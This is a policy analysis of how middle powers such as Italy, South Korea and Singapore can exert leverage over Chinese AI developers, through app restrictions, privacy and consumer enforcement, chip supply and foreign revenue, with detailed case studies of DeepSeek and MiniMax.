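# Middle-power leverage over Chinese frontier AI developers

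## Which developers and states are involved, and what would count as leverage?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. Other governments have little direct authority over those companies, but some control supplies or markets that the Chinese companies use. The Netherlands and Japan license exports of chipmaking machines, and South Korean firms make much of the memory inside AI chips. Regulators in Europe and Asia can decide which apps their citizens may install. Since early 2025, several of these governments have used such powers against Chinese AI companies or tried to bargain with them. It is much less clear whether this has changed how the companies develop their models.

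A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by running text through specialised chips. This adjustment is called training, and running the finished model to answer a user is called inference. When a developer releases open weights, it publishes the numbers, and anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model without the developer's servers. When the weights are closed, users can reach the model only through an app or an API, which is paid access to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Companies charge for API use by the token, a fragment of a word.

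*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, for instance, has 285 billion parameters and activates about 17 billion (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). If it were trained on 10 trillion tokens (an invented figure), its training compute would be 6 × 17 billion × 10 trillion, or about 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, the American chip usually used for comparison, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training, so a thousand of them would need about a month.

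An AI chip has three main parts: a processor that does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sit beside it and feed it data, and a package that connects the two with very dense wiring. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, prints the processor's circuits with lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light. A shortage of any one part limits how many chips can be finished.

### The Chinese developers

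*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while mainly three companies compete at the American frontier. Six of the Chinese companies matter most here.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still held about two-thirds of the company in November 2026. DeepSeek took outside money late, raising $7 billion in May 2026 and then a round that *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) put at $12 billion or more, with the Chinese internet group Tencent among the backers. The company may list in Shanghai; *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) reported that it had hired underwriters. It publishes its main models' weights under a licence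 that allows commercial use, and also sells API access.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, funds its Qwen models from its own business. In November, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had published the weights of earlier flagships but kept those of Qwen4-Max closed. Closed weights give foreign regulators more leverage, because they can cut users off from a closed model much more easily than from one those users have already downloaded. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, also funds its models internally. It has published the weights of its Seed-OSS language models but kept its video generator, Seedance, closed.

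Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up funded by private investors, including Alibaba. In July 2026 it published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, put the model's API price at a third that of Claude Fable 5, then the leading model from the American company Anthropic. Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes the M series. Both Zhipu and MiniMax are listed on the Hong Kong exchange and have published weights for many of their models.

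### How far behind the American models they are

People measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models in months or in percentages, and the two give very different impressions. The gap in months is the time since the best American model reached the score that the best Chinese model has now. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The gap looked shorter on cyber skills alone. Import AI (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as placing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

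Expressing the gap as a percentage makes US and Chinese AI sound almost level. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent, citing Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. These figures are compatible with the estimates given in months. If the leading score rises by half a percent a month, a 3 percent gap is equivalent to six months.

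The most recent comparisons come from Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index. In July, Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came fourth with 55 points, again three behind the leader (박, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, 2026). Three weeks later, TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gave Qwen4-Max 43 points, which puts K3.1 Pro at 46. The company had almost certainly revised the scale, because the same model fell nine points, so the October and November scores should not be compared. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Xinhua, *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进*, 2026), so the three-point gap is probably out of date.

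On hard tasks the distance is plainer. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers set Kimi K3 a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 real software flaws K3 never gained full control of the target, where the best models did so on 20 on average. (The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see that performance.)

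Four to eight months seems a fair working range for the gap in general ability between Chinese and American models in late 2026, with a longer gap on the hardest cyber work. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility of nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If he is right, access to American models helps keep the gap short, and no middle power controls that access.

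### Middle powers and what they hold

*Middle power* here means a state or jurisdiction, other than the United States and China, with enough market, technological or diplomatic weight to affect others. The main ones are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK, Italy, Australia, Canada and Singapore, plus the EU when its members act through it.

Scholars disagree about what counts as a middle power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still have some influence over how companies deploy models. It sets the frontier at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, a threshold taken from Californian law, which makes France and Canada boundary cases because Mistral and Cohere train models below it. The policy analyst Anton Leicht prefers a test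 of economic weight. In *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he describes advanced economies with some niche or source of leverage, roughly the G20 without the United States and China. That shorthand omits Taiwan and Singapore and includes the Netherlands only through the EU's seat, although all three matter for questions about chips.

A Chinese developer needs five things, and middle powers touch them very unevenly.

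| What the developer needs | Where it mostly comes from | What a middle power can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designs, Chinese designs such as Huawei's, rented data centres | Chipmaking machines, memory, foundries, data centres on its soil |
| Money | Parent companies, Chinese investors, stock markets, customers | Payments from its own firms and consumers |
| People and knowledge | Chinese universities, published research, American models' outputs | Visas, university partnerships, joint research |
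| Users | China, and people abroad who use the app, the API or downloaded weights | App stores, government devices, public purchasing, market rules |
| Its government's permission | Beijing | Nothing directly; diplomacy at most |

Chips look like the strongest source of leverage. Chi and Xu report that at MiniMax's open day in December 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building the new M4 model. A chip shortage also affects every developer at once, whereas a ban on one company's app leaves dozens of rivals untouched. But developers are starting to use Chinese substitutes. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat-2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, and China Telecom used 8,192 Huawei chips for Xing4.1-Preview. Chi and Xu write for a state newspaper with an interest in reporting such progress, though Gul also reports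 that LongCat used no Nvidia hardware.

Users give middle powers less leverage over Chinese developers than their numbers suggest. According to Xinhua, Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, over the year to July 2026. A download brings the developer reputation and perhaps later customers, but no fee. Figures for what the companies earn abroad have to come from their accounts.

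Middle powers also depend on Chinese developers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides the world into producer states and dependent states, and estimates that two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. Its main case is from June 2026, when the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The paper recommends open-weight models as one protection against another such cutoff, and the leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. A government that shuts them out therefore loses some of that protection.

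### When a threat works

Leverage is the ability to change a developer's conduct or capacity by giving, withholding or threatening to withhold something it needs. Withholding can work without the developer's cooperation: a company that cannot get chips has fewer chips, whatever it decides. A threat has to change a decision, and it does so only if

p × L > C

where L is what the developer loses if the government carries out the threat, p is the chance, in the developer's eyes, that it will, and C is the cost of complying.

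Suppose a developer earns $40 million a year in a country whose government demands safety tests that would cost $15 million, and threatens to block the developer's app and API if it refuses. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance of a block, refusing has an expected cost of $20 million, so it should run the tests. If it thinks the chance is 25%, the expected cost is only $10 million, so it refuses. Now suppose a block would also force local firms to spend $30 million on replacements. Unless ministers think the block is worth at least that much, the developer can reasonably guess that they are bluffing and lower its estimate of the chance of a block towards zero.

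This calculation assumes that complying would prevent the block. If the block is coming anyway, the developer loses the $40 million either way and can save the $15 million by not complying. The calculation also leaves out the political part of C. A Chinese company that let a foreign agency inspect an unreleased model might have to answer to the Chinese government for it, and that could outweigh anything a mid-sized market can offer.

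### Three aims and a four-step test

Governments pursue at least three aims with these measures, which public debate often conflates. One is to protect their own users, for example by keeping citizens' data off Chinese servers. A ban on government devices can achieve that completely without changing what the developer does. Another is to slow the developer down, which requires restricting its access to chips, money or people. A third is to make its models safer through better testing, stronger safeguards or more caution about release.

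Achieving one aim may not help with another, and can even work against it. A ministry that bans the Kimi app and runs the downloaded weights on its own servers protects its data but also gives Moonshot a user. It does nothing to improve the safeguards, which did not stop K3 from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American tests. Slowing a developer may not make it more careful either, since a company short of chips may use the ones it has to improve capability. Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, concludes that middle powers should concentrate on how AI is deployed and give up on constraining frontier development. This amounts to pursuing the first aim, and whether it is good advice depends on whether the other two are out of reach.

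Four questions, asked in order, show how far a measure got:

1. Did the government enforce it?
2. Did it reach something the developer needs?
3. Did the developer change its conduct?
4. Did frontier training change, meaning the compute, data, methods or safety work behind the company's most capable models?

A measure that protects users may need only the first. A claim to have slowed Chinese AI or made it safer needs the fourth, which is easy to confuse with the third. Gul describes how ByteDance paused the worldwide release of Seedance in 2026 after major film studios threatened to sue. ByteDance wanted foreign markets, so the threat changed its plans. But the pause was a decision about selling a finished model, so it isn't evidence that ByteDance trains the next one differently.

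The fourth question also requires working out how much of a change a middle power caused. MiniMax redesigned M4 from its architecture to its hardware because computing power was scarce, which is a real change in training. That scarcity comes partly from American limits on chip sales, Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines, and the global shortage of AI chips. A middle power can take credit only for the part of the scarcity that would disappear if it lifted its own controls.

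## What did the DeepSeek restrictions change?

DeepSeek released its chatbot app in January 2025, and by the 27th it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Over the next three weeks, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea all restricted it. Their measures restricted different things and none stopped all use of DeepSeek, though the press called most of them bans. All four governments relied on existing powers over privacy, consumer protection or their own computers, not on general AI statutes.

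People can use a DeepSeek model in several ways, and a government needs a different tool to block each one. It can keep the model off its own devices simply by instructing its staff. Apple and Google run a separate app store for each country, so they or the developer can withdraw an app from one country's store. That stops new installations, but copies already on people's phones keep working. To block the website, the government has to get the developer to turn away local visitors or order internet providers to block the address. The API is a separate route that other companies use to build DeepSeek's model into their own products, whose users may never see DeepSeek's name.

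Downloaded weights are the hardest to control because they run without DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek then receives no data, so a privacy regulator has little to hold the company responsible for.

### Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. It added that it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

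The Garante disagreed, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and Italians could use DeepSeek. The *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the Garante's order, found that DeepSeek had failed to explain its legal grounds for processing data and had published its privacy policy only in English. DeepSeek also stored the data in China without the required safeguards, had no representative in the EU, and had not answered the Garante's main questions. The Garante used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a regulator limit or forbid processing, to impose a "definitive limitation" on DeepSeek's handling of the data of anyone in Italy. The order took effect as soon as DeepSeek received it, and disobeying it carries fines and a criminal penalty. The Garante set no end date and kept its investigation open.

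In practice the order changed much less than its wording suggests. DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app, and Italians who had installed it reported that it still worked after the order. On the day of the order, the Garante noted that the website still opened and that registered users could log in. More than ten months later, on 10 December 2025, officials from the AGCM, a different Italian authority, messaged the chatbot while gathering evidence for a consumer case and got a reply, which the agency cites in its decision (AGCM, 2025). The Garante's order was binding, but DeepSeek had not complied with it, at least on the website.

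The AGCM, Italy's competition authority, also enforces consumer law. It opened its case on 2 April 2025 under the Consumer Code's rules on unfair commercial practices. It alleged that DeepSeek did not properly warn users about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. The only warnings were short lines in English saying that the text was AI-generated and "for reference only".

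At first DeepSeek did not respond, so the AGCM published its notice in its official bulletin in June. In August the company asked to see the file, and by September it had lawyers in Milan and a draft of its proposed commitments. The AGCM accepted the final version on 16 December and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek agreed to put permanent warnings in Italian under the chat box and on the sign-up page, with another after answers on medical, legal or financial matters. It also agreed to translate its terms of use and work on reducing hallucinations. These commitments are binding and have no end date. The AGCM can fine DeepSeek between €10,000 and €10 million for breaking them, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches.

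The warnings had appeared by the following spring, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). The authority had settled similar cases with the French developer Mistral and a chatbot service called NOVA AI, so this looks like ordinary consumer enforcement rather than a policy on China. It requires DeepSeek to warn the Italians whose questions it is processing, although another Italian authority has forbidden the company to process Italians' data. The consumer decision does not lift that privacy order.

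### South Korea

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025. The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), soon sent questions to DeepSeek's headquarters and began testing the service. The app was removed from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's app stores on the evening of 15 February, according to the Associated Press's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). DW's *DeepSeek* (2025) noted that existing users could keep using the app, and GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* reported that the website stayed open.

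Whether this was a ban depends on how one reads a regulator's recommendation. The PIPC advised DeepSeek to suspend the service while it made improvements, and DeepSeek "accepted", in the commission's words quoted by Fortune (2025). Nam Seok, who ran the investigation, later insisted that DeepSeek had recognised its own shortcomings and suspended downloads voluntarily. He also said the company could decide when to resume them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. Still, DeepSeek acted only after the PIPC started asking questions, and refusing would probably have led to a formal order.

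The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. The data sent to Volcano, a Chinese cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, included the text users typed into the chatbot. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to fix security weaknesses and improve the interface. The PIPC replied that this did not require sending users' prompts.

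Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) gives the PIPC's estimate that the transfers may have affected around 1.5 million users. The PIPC seems to have multiplied about 50,000 daily users by 30 days, which would count a person who used the app daily 30 times. The true number may therefore be lower, though perhaps not by much, since the Associated Press cited an estimate of about 1.2 million Korean users in late January.

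The commission issued corrective recommendations for clear breaches of the law and improvement recommendations for less clear-cut matters, such as security and children's data. Under the corrective recommendations, DeepSeek was to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) explains that a corrective recommendation isn't binding by itself, but counts as a legal order if the company accepts it within ten days. The company must then report on its progress within 60 days.

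Downloads resumed on 28 April, four days after the announcement. DeepSeek had by then accepted only some of the recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, and the PIPC had not yet been able to check whether Volcano had deleted the prompts. Digital Policy Alert's regulatory timeline, *Republic of Korea*, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

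Separately, Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers in February 2025, citing possible leaks as well as data collection. A better privacy policy might satisfy the PIPC without persuading the defence ministry to lift its block.

### Taiwan, Australia and the later American order

Taiwan and Australia restricted government use of DeepSeek in early February 2025, before the Korean suspension. Taiwan cited security grounds in barring its government departments from using DeepSeek's AI services, and Australia barred the services from all government devices, as Benzinga reported. A government can restrict its own staff this way without showing that DeepSeek broke any law and without DeepSeek's cooperation. Neither ban applied to private users.

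The United States imposed a similar but broader restriction much later. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security released an order telling federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The legal basis was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, so it affects a contractor that has put downloaded weights inside its own software, even if DeepSeek never receives any data from it. American businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek's products.

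The table shows which kinds of access each measure covered.

| Measure | Government devices | App stores | Website | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, privacy order (January 2025) | Not singled out | App already withdrawn | Covered on paper, but still open in December 2025 | Covered on paper | No |
| Italy, consumer case (December 2025) | No | Warnings only | Warnings only | No | No |
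| South Korea, suspension (February to April 2025) | No | Closed to new downloads | No | No | No |
| Korean ministries, Taiwan and Australia (February 2025) | Yes | No | On government systems | Unclear | Unclear |
| United States (October 2026) | Yes | No | On agency systems | Yes, including inside suppliers' products | Yes, including inside suppliers' products |

### Did people stop using it?

The most detailed figures come from South Korea, where the analytics service Mobile Index tracks app use. DeepSeek's daily users peaked at 191,556 on 28 January 2025, then fell to 132,781 and 96,751 over the next two days, according to Bloomingbit. The app had therefore lost about half its daily users before the ministries blocked it in February. By 4 February it had 74,688. Daily installations fell even faster over the same week, from 171,257 to 20,452, according to The Asia Business Daily's *With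 Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'*. These declines occurred at least 11 days before the app left the stores.

The Korean press attributed the fall to security fears and to employers blocking the app, and both probably contributed. Curiosity about a new product also fades. DeepSeek was also limiting new registrations in late January, citing what it called large-scale malicious attacks. In China, where the app faced no such restrictions, average monthly downloads fell by more than 72 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*.

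The suspension must have prevented some installations, but roughly 1.5 million at most. That figure assumes people would have kept installing the app at the 4 February rate for the 72 days it was missing from the stores. The rate was falling quickly, so the real loss was probably much smaller, and anyone who wanted the chatbot could use the website instead. The app was also free, so losing a user cost DeepSeek little immediate revenue.

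Some people credited the suspension with helping ChatGPT. It may have provided a small boost, but the evidence is weak. The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* reports that ChatGPT's daily users in South Korea rose from 760,766 on 16 February to 829,459 on the 17th, the day the PIPC announced the suspension. But the 16th was a Sunday and the 17th a Monday, when many people go back to work. ChatGPT had also been growing since January, including while DeepSeek was at its peak.

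### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek made most of its known changes during the Korean case.

| Subject | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|
| Local representative | Appointed one in South Korea after the PIPC's inquiry |
| Use of prompts for training | Let users opt out from 17 March 2025 |
| Privacy policy | Submitted a revised version on 28 March and published a Korean one on 28 April |
| Transfers abroad | Named the four foreign recipients and told Korean users they could refuse |
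| Prompts sent to Volcano | Stopped sending them, on 10 April by two accounts and 10 March by another |
| Children | Added an age check |
| False answers | Added warnings in Italian by April 2026 |

DeepSeek also deleted a clause from its policy saying that it recorded users' typing patterns. It told the PIPC that it had never recorded them.

DeepSeek still sends Korean users' data to four companies, three of them in China, though the new policy discloses those transfers. It also continued to publish its models' weights, including those of V4 in April 2026.

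The difference between DeepSeek's responses fits the p × L > C calculation fairly well. The PIPC and the AGCM mainly asked for documents, settings and warnings, which cost little. The PIPC's chairman, Ko Hak-su, also said DeepSeek had described the Korean market as important to it, according to The Asia Business Daily (2025). The Garante, by contrast, objected to how DeepSeek stored data in China. Meeting that objection could have required expensive changes to DeepSeek's systems, and the company had just said it had no plans for Italy.

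The regulators also differed in whether they offered DeepSeek a way to resolve its case. The PIPC listed corrections DeepSeek had to make before downloads could resume, and the AGCM closed its case in return for commitments. The Garante issued its order two days after its first letter and set no conditions for lifting it, which left DeepSeek with less to gain by complying. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of this difference from that of the burden of compliance. DeepSeek may also have become better at dealing with foreign regulators during 2025, since it ignored the AGCM's first notice in April but had hired lawyers by September.

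### Whether slowing DeepSeek was ever the aim

The regulators could fairly object to being judged by their effect on Chinese AI. The Garante's press release on its order, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), gives the purpose as protecting Italian users' data. In Seoul, Nam said that if DeepSeek followed the recommendations, its data protection would meet Korean legal standards. Ko went further, saying that companies' use of open-source models was "fundamentally something to be encouraged", provided that agencies watched for security problems. He is unlikely to have said this if the PIPC had wanted to hold DeepSeek back.

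This objection seems right, and it makes the Korean case look like a modest success. Users got an explanation of where their data went and some control over it, although it was still unverified that the old prompts had been deleted when downloads resumed. The Italian privacy order does worse even by this standard, because Italians could still type personal information into the website months later. The government bans meet the standard as long as staff obey them.

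The American order is harder to classify. Its legal purpose is procurement security, but *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports it alongside the contest with China over AI and American companies' complaints that Chinese rivals distil their models. Taking DeepSeek out of government software might also discourage contractors from using it elsewhere. Even then, the order would affect sales of finished models more directly than the training of new ones.

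### Did any of it affect training?

The Italian consumer case comes closest to changing how DeepSeek trains its models. DeepSeek said it would filter out low-quality data in pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In post-training, which later adjusts the model's behaviour, it would use specially written questions and answers, along with a reward model (a separate model that scores answers during training), to penalise hallucinations. The AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, welcomed this as an attempt to address the cause of hallucinations.

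The case probably changed little here. In its filing, which the authority published as *DeepSeek/Informativa su "allucinazioni"* (AGCM, 2025), DeepSeek writes that it has already built question-and-answer pairs, tuned its reward model and added live web search. Its promise to hold workshops for staff on Italian consumer law and then write further question-and-answer pairs with that law in mind appears to be new. The filing contains no baseline hallucination rate and no target. Any developer wants fewer false answers anyway, and the AGCM thought that the warnings alone would have settled its complaint.

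The Korean opt-out affects training differently, by letting people withhold their prompts. The amount of text is probably tiny. If each of the 50,000 daily users sent ten prompts of 100 tokens (both invented figures), they would produce 50 million tokens a day, or 1.5 billion a month. If all of them opted out, a training run on 10 trillion tokens would lose 0.015 percent of its data for each month of prompts. Real prompts may be more useful than their share of the data suggests, because they show what people ask for, but DeepSeek has users in many other countries.

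South Korea's regulator can go further than this. In a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, it ordered the destruction of an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It asked DeepSeek to delete prompts, but not models. An order to destroy a DeepSeek model would have been hard to carry out, since anyone could already have downloaded the weights.

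## How much do Chinese developers depend on foreign revenue?

DeepSeek lost little money when South Korea suspended downloads of its app, because the app was free. Companies that charge for subscriptions or API access would lose more if a country shut them out. The best evidence of how much more comes from the accounts that MiniMax and Zhipu have had to publish since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

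### What MiniMax and Zhipu earn and spend

MiniMax had revenue of $79.0 million in 2025 and spent $252.8 million on research and development, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). About 73 percent of the revenue came from outside mainland China, a category that includes Hong Kong. MiniMax had more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The table compares that half-year with the same period for Zhipu, as reported in Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

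| First half of 2026 | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $116.6 million | RMB 954 million (about $142 million) |
| Gross profit | $20.8 million | RMB 252 million (about $37 million) |
| Research and development | $296.9 million | RMB 2,131 million (about $317 million) |
| Revenue from API access and related services | 63.4% | 86.5% |
| Revenue from outside mainland China | 60.8% | No split by country |
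| Raised from investors in July 2026 | About $2.0 billion | About $4.0 billion |

Revenue overstates what customers contribute to research, because some of it pays for the computing that answers their requests. Gross profit is what remains after those costs. MiniMax's gross profit from all its customers, Chinese and foreign, equalled 7 percent of its research spending, and Zhipu's equalled 12 percent. Zhipu's overseas share would be useful to know, but even if every customer were foreign and all of them left, the company would lose gross profit worth about an eighth of its research budget.

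MiniMax's foreign share of revenue fell from 71.8 percent in the first half of 2025 to 60.8 percent a year later. Its revenue outside the mainland more than tripled over that period, but its mainland revenue grew fivefold. A change in what MiniMax sells explains most of the shift. In the first nine months of 2025, about 82 percent of its consumer revenue came from outside the mainland, compared with only about half of its API and enterprise revenue. By the first half of 2026, API and enterprise sales had become the larger part of its business. If the foreign share of each type of revenue had stayed the same, the new sales mix would have produced an overall foreign share of 62 percent, very close to the actual 60.8 percent.

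### Which countries the money comes from

*Financial Information*, a chapter of MiniMax's draft prospectus, breaks down the company's revenue by country for January to September 2025. The last two rows below are the regional totals minus the countries that MiniMax lists separately.

| Place | Revenue, January to September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | $14.4 million | 26.9% |
| Singapore | $13.0 million | 24.3% |
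| United States | $10.9 million | 20.4% |
| Europe, the Middle East and Africa | $8.1 million | 15.2% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | $5.3 million | 9.9% |
| Rest of the Americas | $1.7 million | 3.3% |

The fifth of revenue that came from the United States gives middle powers no leverage, because only the US government can cut it off. The other rows give upper limits on how much revenue middle powers supplied. The EU and the UK together supplied at most 15.2 percent, and probably much less, because the same row includes Israel and Turkey. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Australia, together with India, Hong Kong and others, supplied 9.9 percent. Canada supplied at most 3.3 percent.

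Singapore seems to be the exception. It has about six million people but accounts for almost a quarter of MiniMax's revenue, though much of that revenue probably depends little on users in Singapore. MiniMax assigns consumer revenue to the customer's billing address and API revenue to the country where the customer is incorporated, so API revenue from a regional head office incorporated in Singapore counts as Singaporean wherever that office's own customers live.

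One customer may account for most of it. An unnamed buyer, "Customer C" in the *Accountant's Report* attached to the same draft, paid MiniMax $9.4 million in 2024. That is more than MiniMax earned that year in mainland China ($9.2 million), in the United States ($5.0 million) or in all the smaller markets together ($4.9 million). Only Singapore's total, $11.5 million, is large enough to contain it. The payment also exceeds everything MiniMax earned from API and enterprise sales in 2024, so at least part of it must have been for advertising. Customer C is therefore probably an advertising intermediary that sells space in Talkie, MiniMax's app for chatting with virtual characters, to advertisers elsewhere. (The inference fails if Customer C is a group with companies in several countries, which the accounting rules would allow.)

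If this is right, blocking Talkie in Singapore would barely reduce Singapore's share of the revenue, because most of the people who see the advertisements are elsewhere. To cut that revenue, the government would have to stop a company in Singapore from paying MiniMax. It has some legal reach of that kind, because MiniMax lists two Singapore subsidiaries, SUBSUP and NanoNoble, that operate its consumer products. NanoNoble also operates its API platform. But MiniMax could set up a replacement in another country, and the intermediary could pay from abroad.

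### Users and paying users

The large user totals that companies report can include few paying customers. MiniMax had 212 million users by the end of September 2025, but that total counts every registered web account and every device on which someone has ever opened one of its apps, so one person can appear several times. About 27.6 million accounts and devices were active in an average month, and 1.77 million users, less than 1% of the total, paid during the nine months to the end of September, according to the summary of MiniMax's draft prospectus.

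The average business customer also brought in several hundred times as much revenue as the average paying consumer. Excluding advertising, paying consumers spent an average of about $15 in nine months. API and enterprise sales came to $15.4 million, but only about 2,500 customers spent $50 or more on the API platform, which works out to roughly $6,000 each. That average is a little too high because the sales include some revenue from smaller customers.

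An app-store removal like the Korean one would therefore affect most of MiniMax's users but less than half of its revenue. To cut off the remaining revenue, a government would have to block the API or forbid its own companies to pay for it. Zhipu depends even more on API sales. It reported 7.4 million enterprise and developer users at the end of August 2026, but this too is a count of users, some of whom may never have paid.

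### What happens if a market closes

Suppose a middle power supplies 5 percent of MiniMax's revenue and closes its market completely. Then suppose that a bloc supplying 30 percent does the same. Using the figures for the first half of 2026, and assuming that these customers are as profitable as the average:

| Loss over six months | 5% market | 30% bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.8 million | $35.0 million |
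| As a share of research spending | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| Gross profit | $1.0 million | $6.2 million |
| As a share of research spending | 0.4% | 2.1% |

The loss would be between the revenue and gross profit figures. It would be close to the revenue figure if MiniMax had already paid for the computing and could not use it for anything else. But computing is scarce, so MiniMax would more likely use it to serve other customers. It might even use some for training, since it says it runs training and inference on a shared system and moves capacity between them. Losing the 30 percent bloc would free computing that costs about $29 million every six months, almost a tenth of the research budget. MiniMax could then have less money but slightly more computing for its next model, at least for a while.

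The 5 percent case is realistic for a large middle power, but the 30 percent bloc is harder to assemble. In 2025, all markets outside mainland China, the United States and Singapore, including Israel, India, Turkey and Brazil, together supplied 28.4 percent of revenue. A bloc of middle powers would therefore almost certainly need Singapore to reach 30 percent, and Singapore's share is the most likely to be reassigned on paper to another country.

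These sums can serve as L in the p × L > C test. The 5 percent market is worth about $12 million a year in revenue and $2 million in gross profit, so even if MiniMax were certain of being blocked, it would lose less by leaving than by paying for the $15 million of safety tests in the earlier example. The 30 percent bloc is worth about $70 million a year in revenue but only $12 million in gross profit. If L is revenue, MiniMax should run the tests even if it puts the chance of a block at 25 percent, but if L is gross profit, it should refuse however credible the threat. A cheaper demand, such as a translated privacy policy or a published test report, could succeed in either case.

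In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's gross margin was 69 percent on API and enterprise sales but only 5 percent on consumer sales. The gap has probably narrowed, because the overall margin was 17.9 percent in the first half of 2026, when API and enterprise sales made up most of the revenue. Still, a government that wanted to cost MiniMax money would do better to target its business customers than its far more numerous app users.

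### Who pays for training instead

Chinese developers get most of their funding from investors. MiniMax raised HK$4.8 billion ($614 million) in its January listing, according to Reuters (2026). Including the shares and bonds it sold in July, it raised about $2.6 billion in seven months, about 20 times its revenue from outside mainland China from the start of 2025 to June 2026. Zhipu's July share sale alone would pay for six years of research at its first-half rate of spending.

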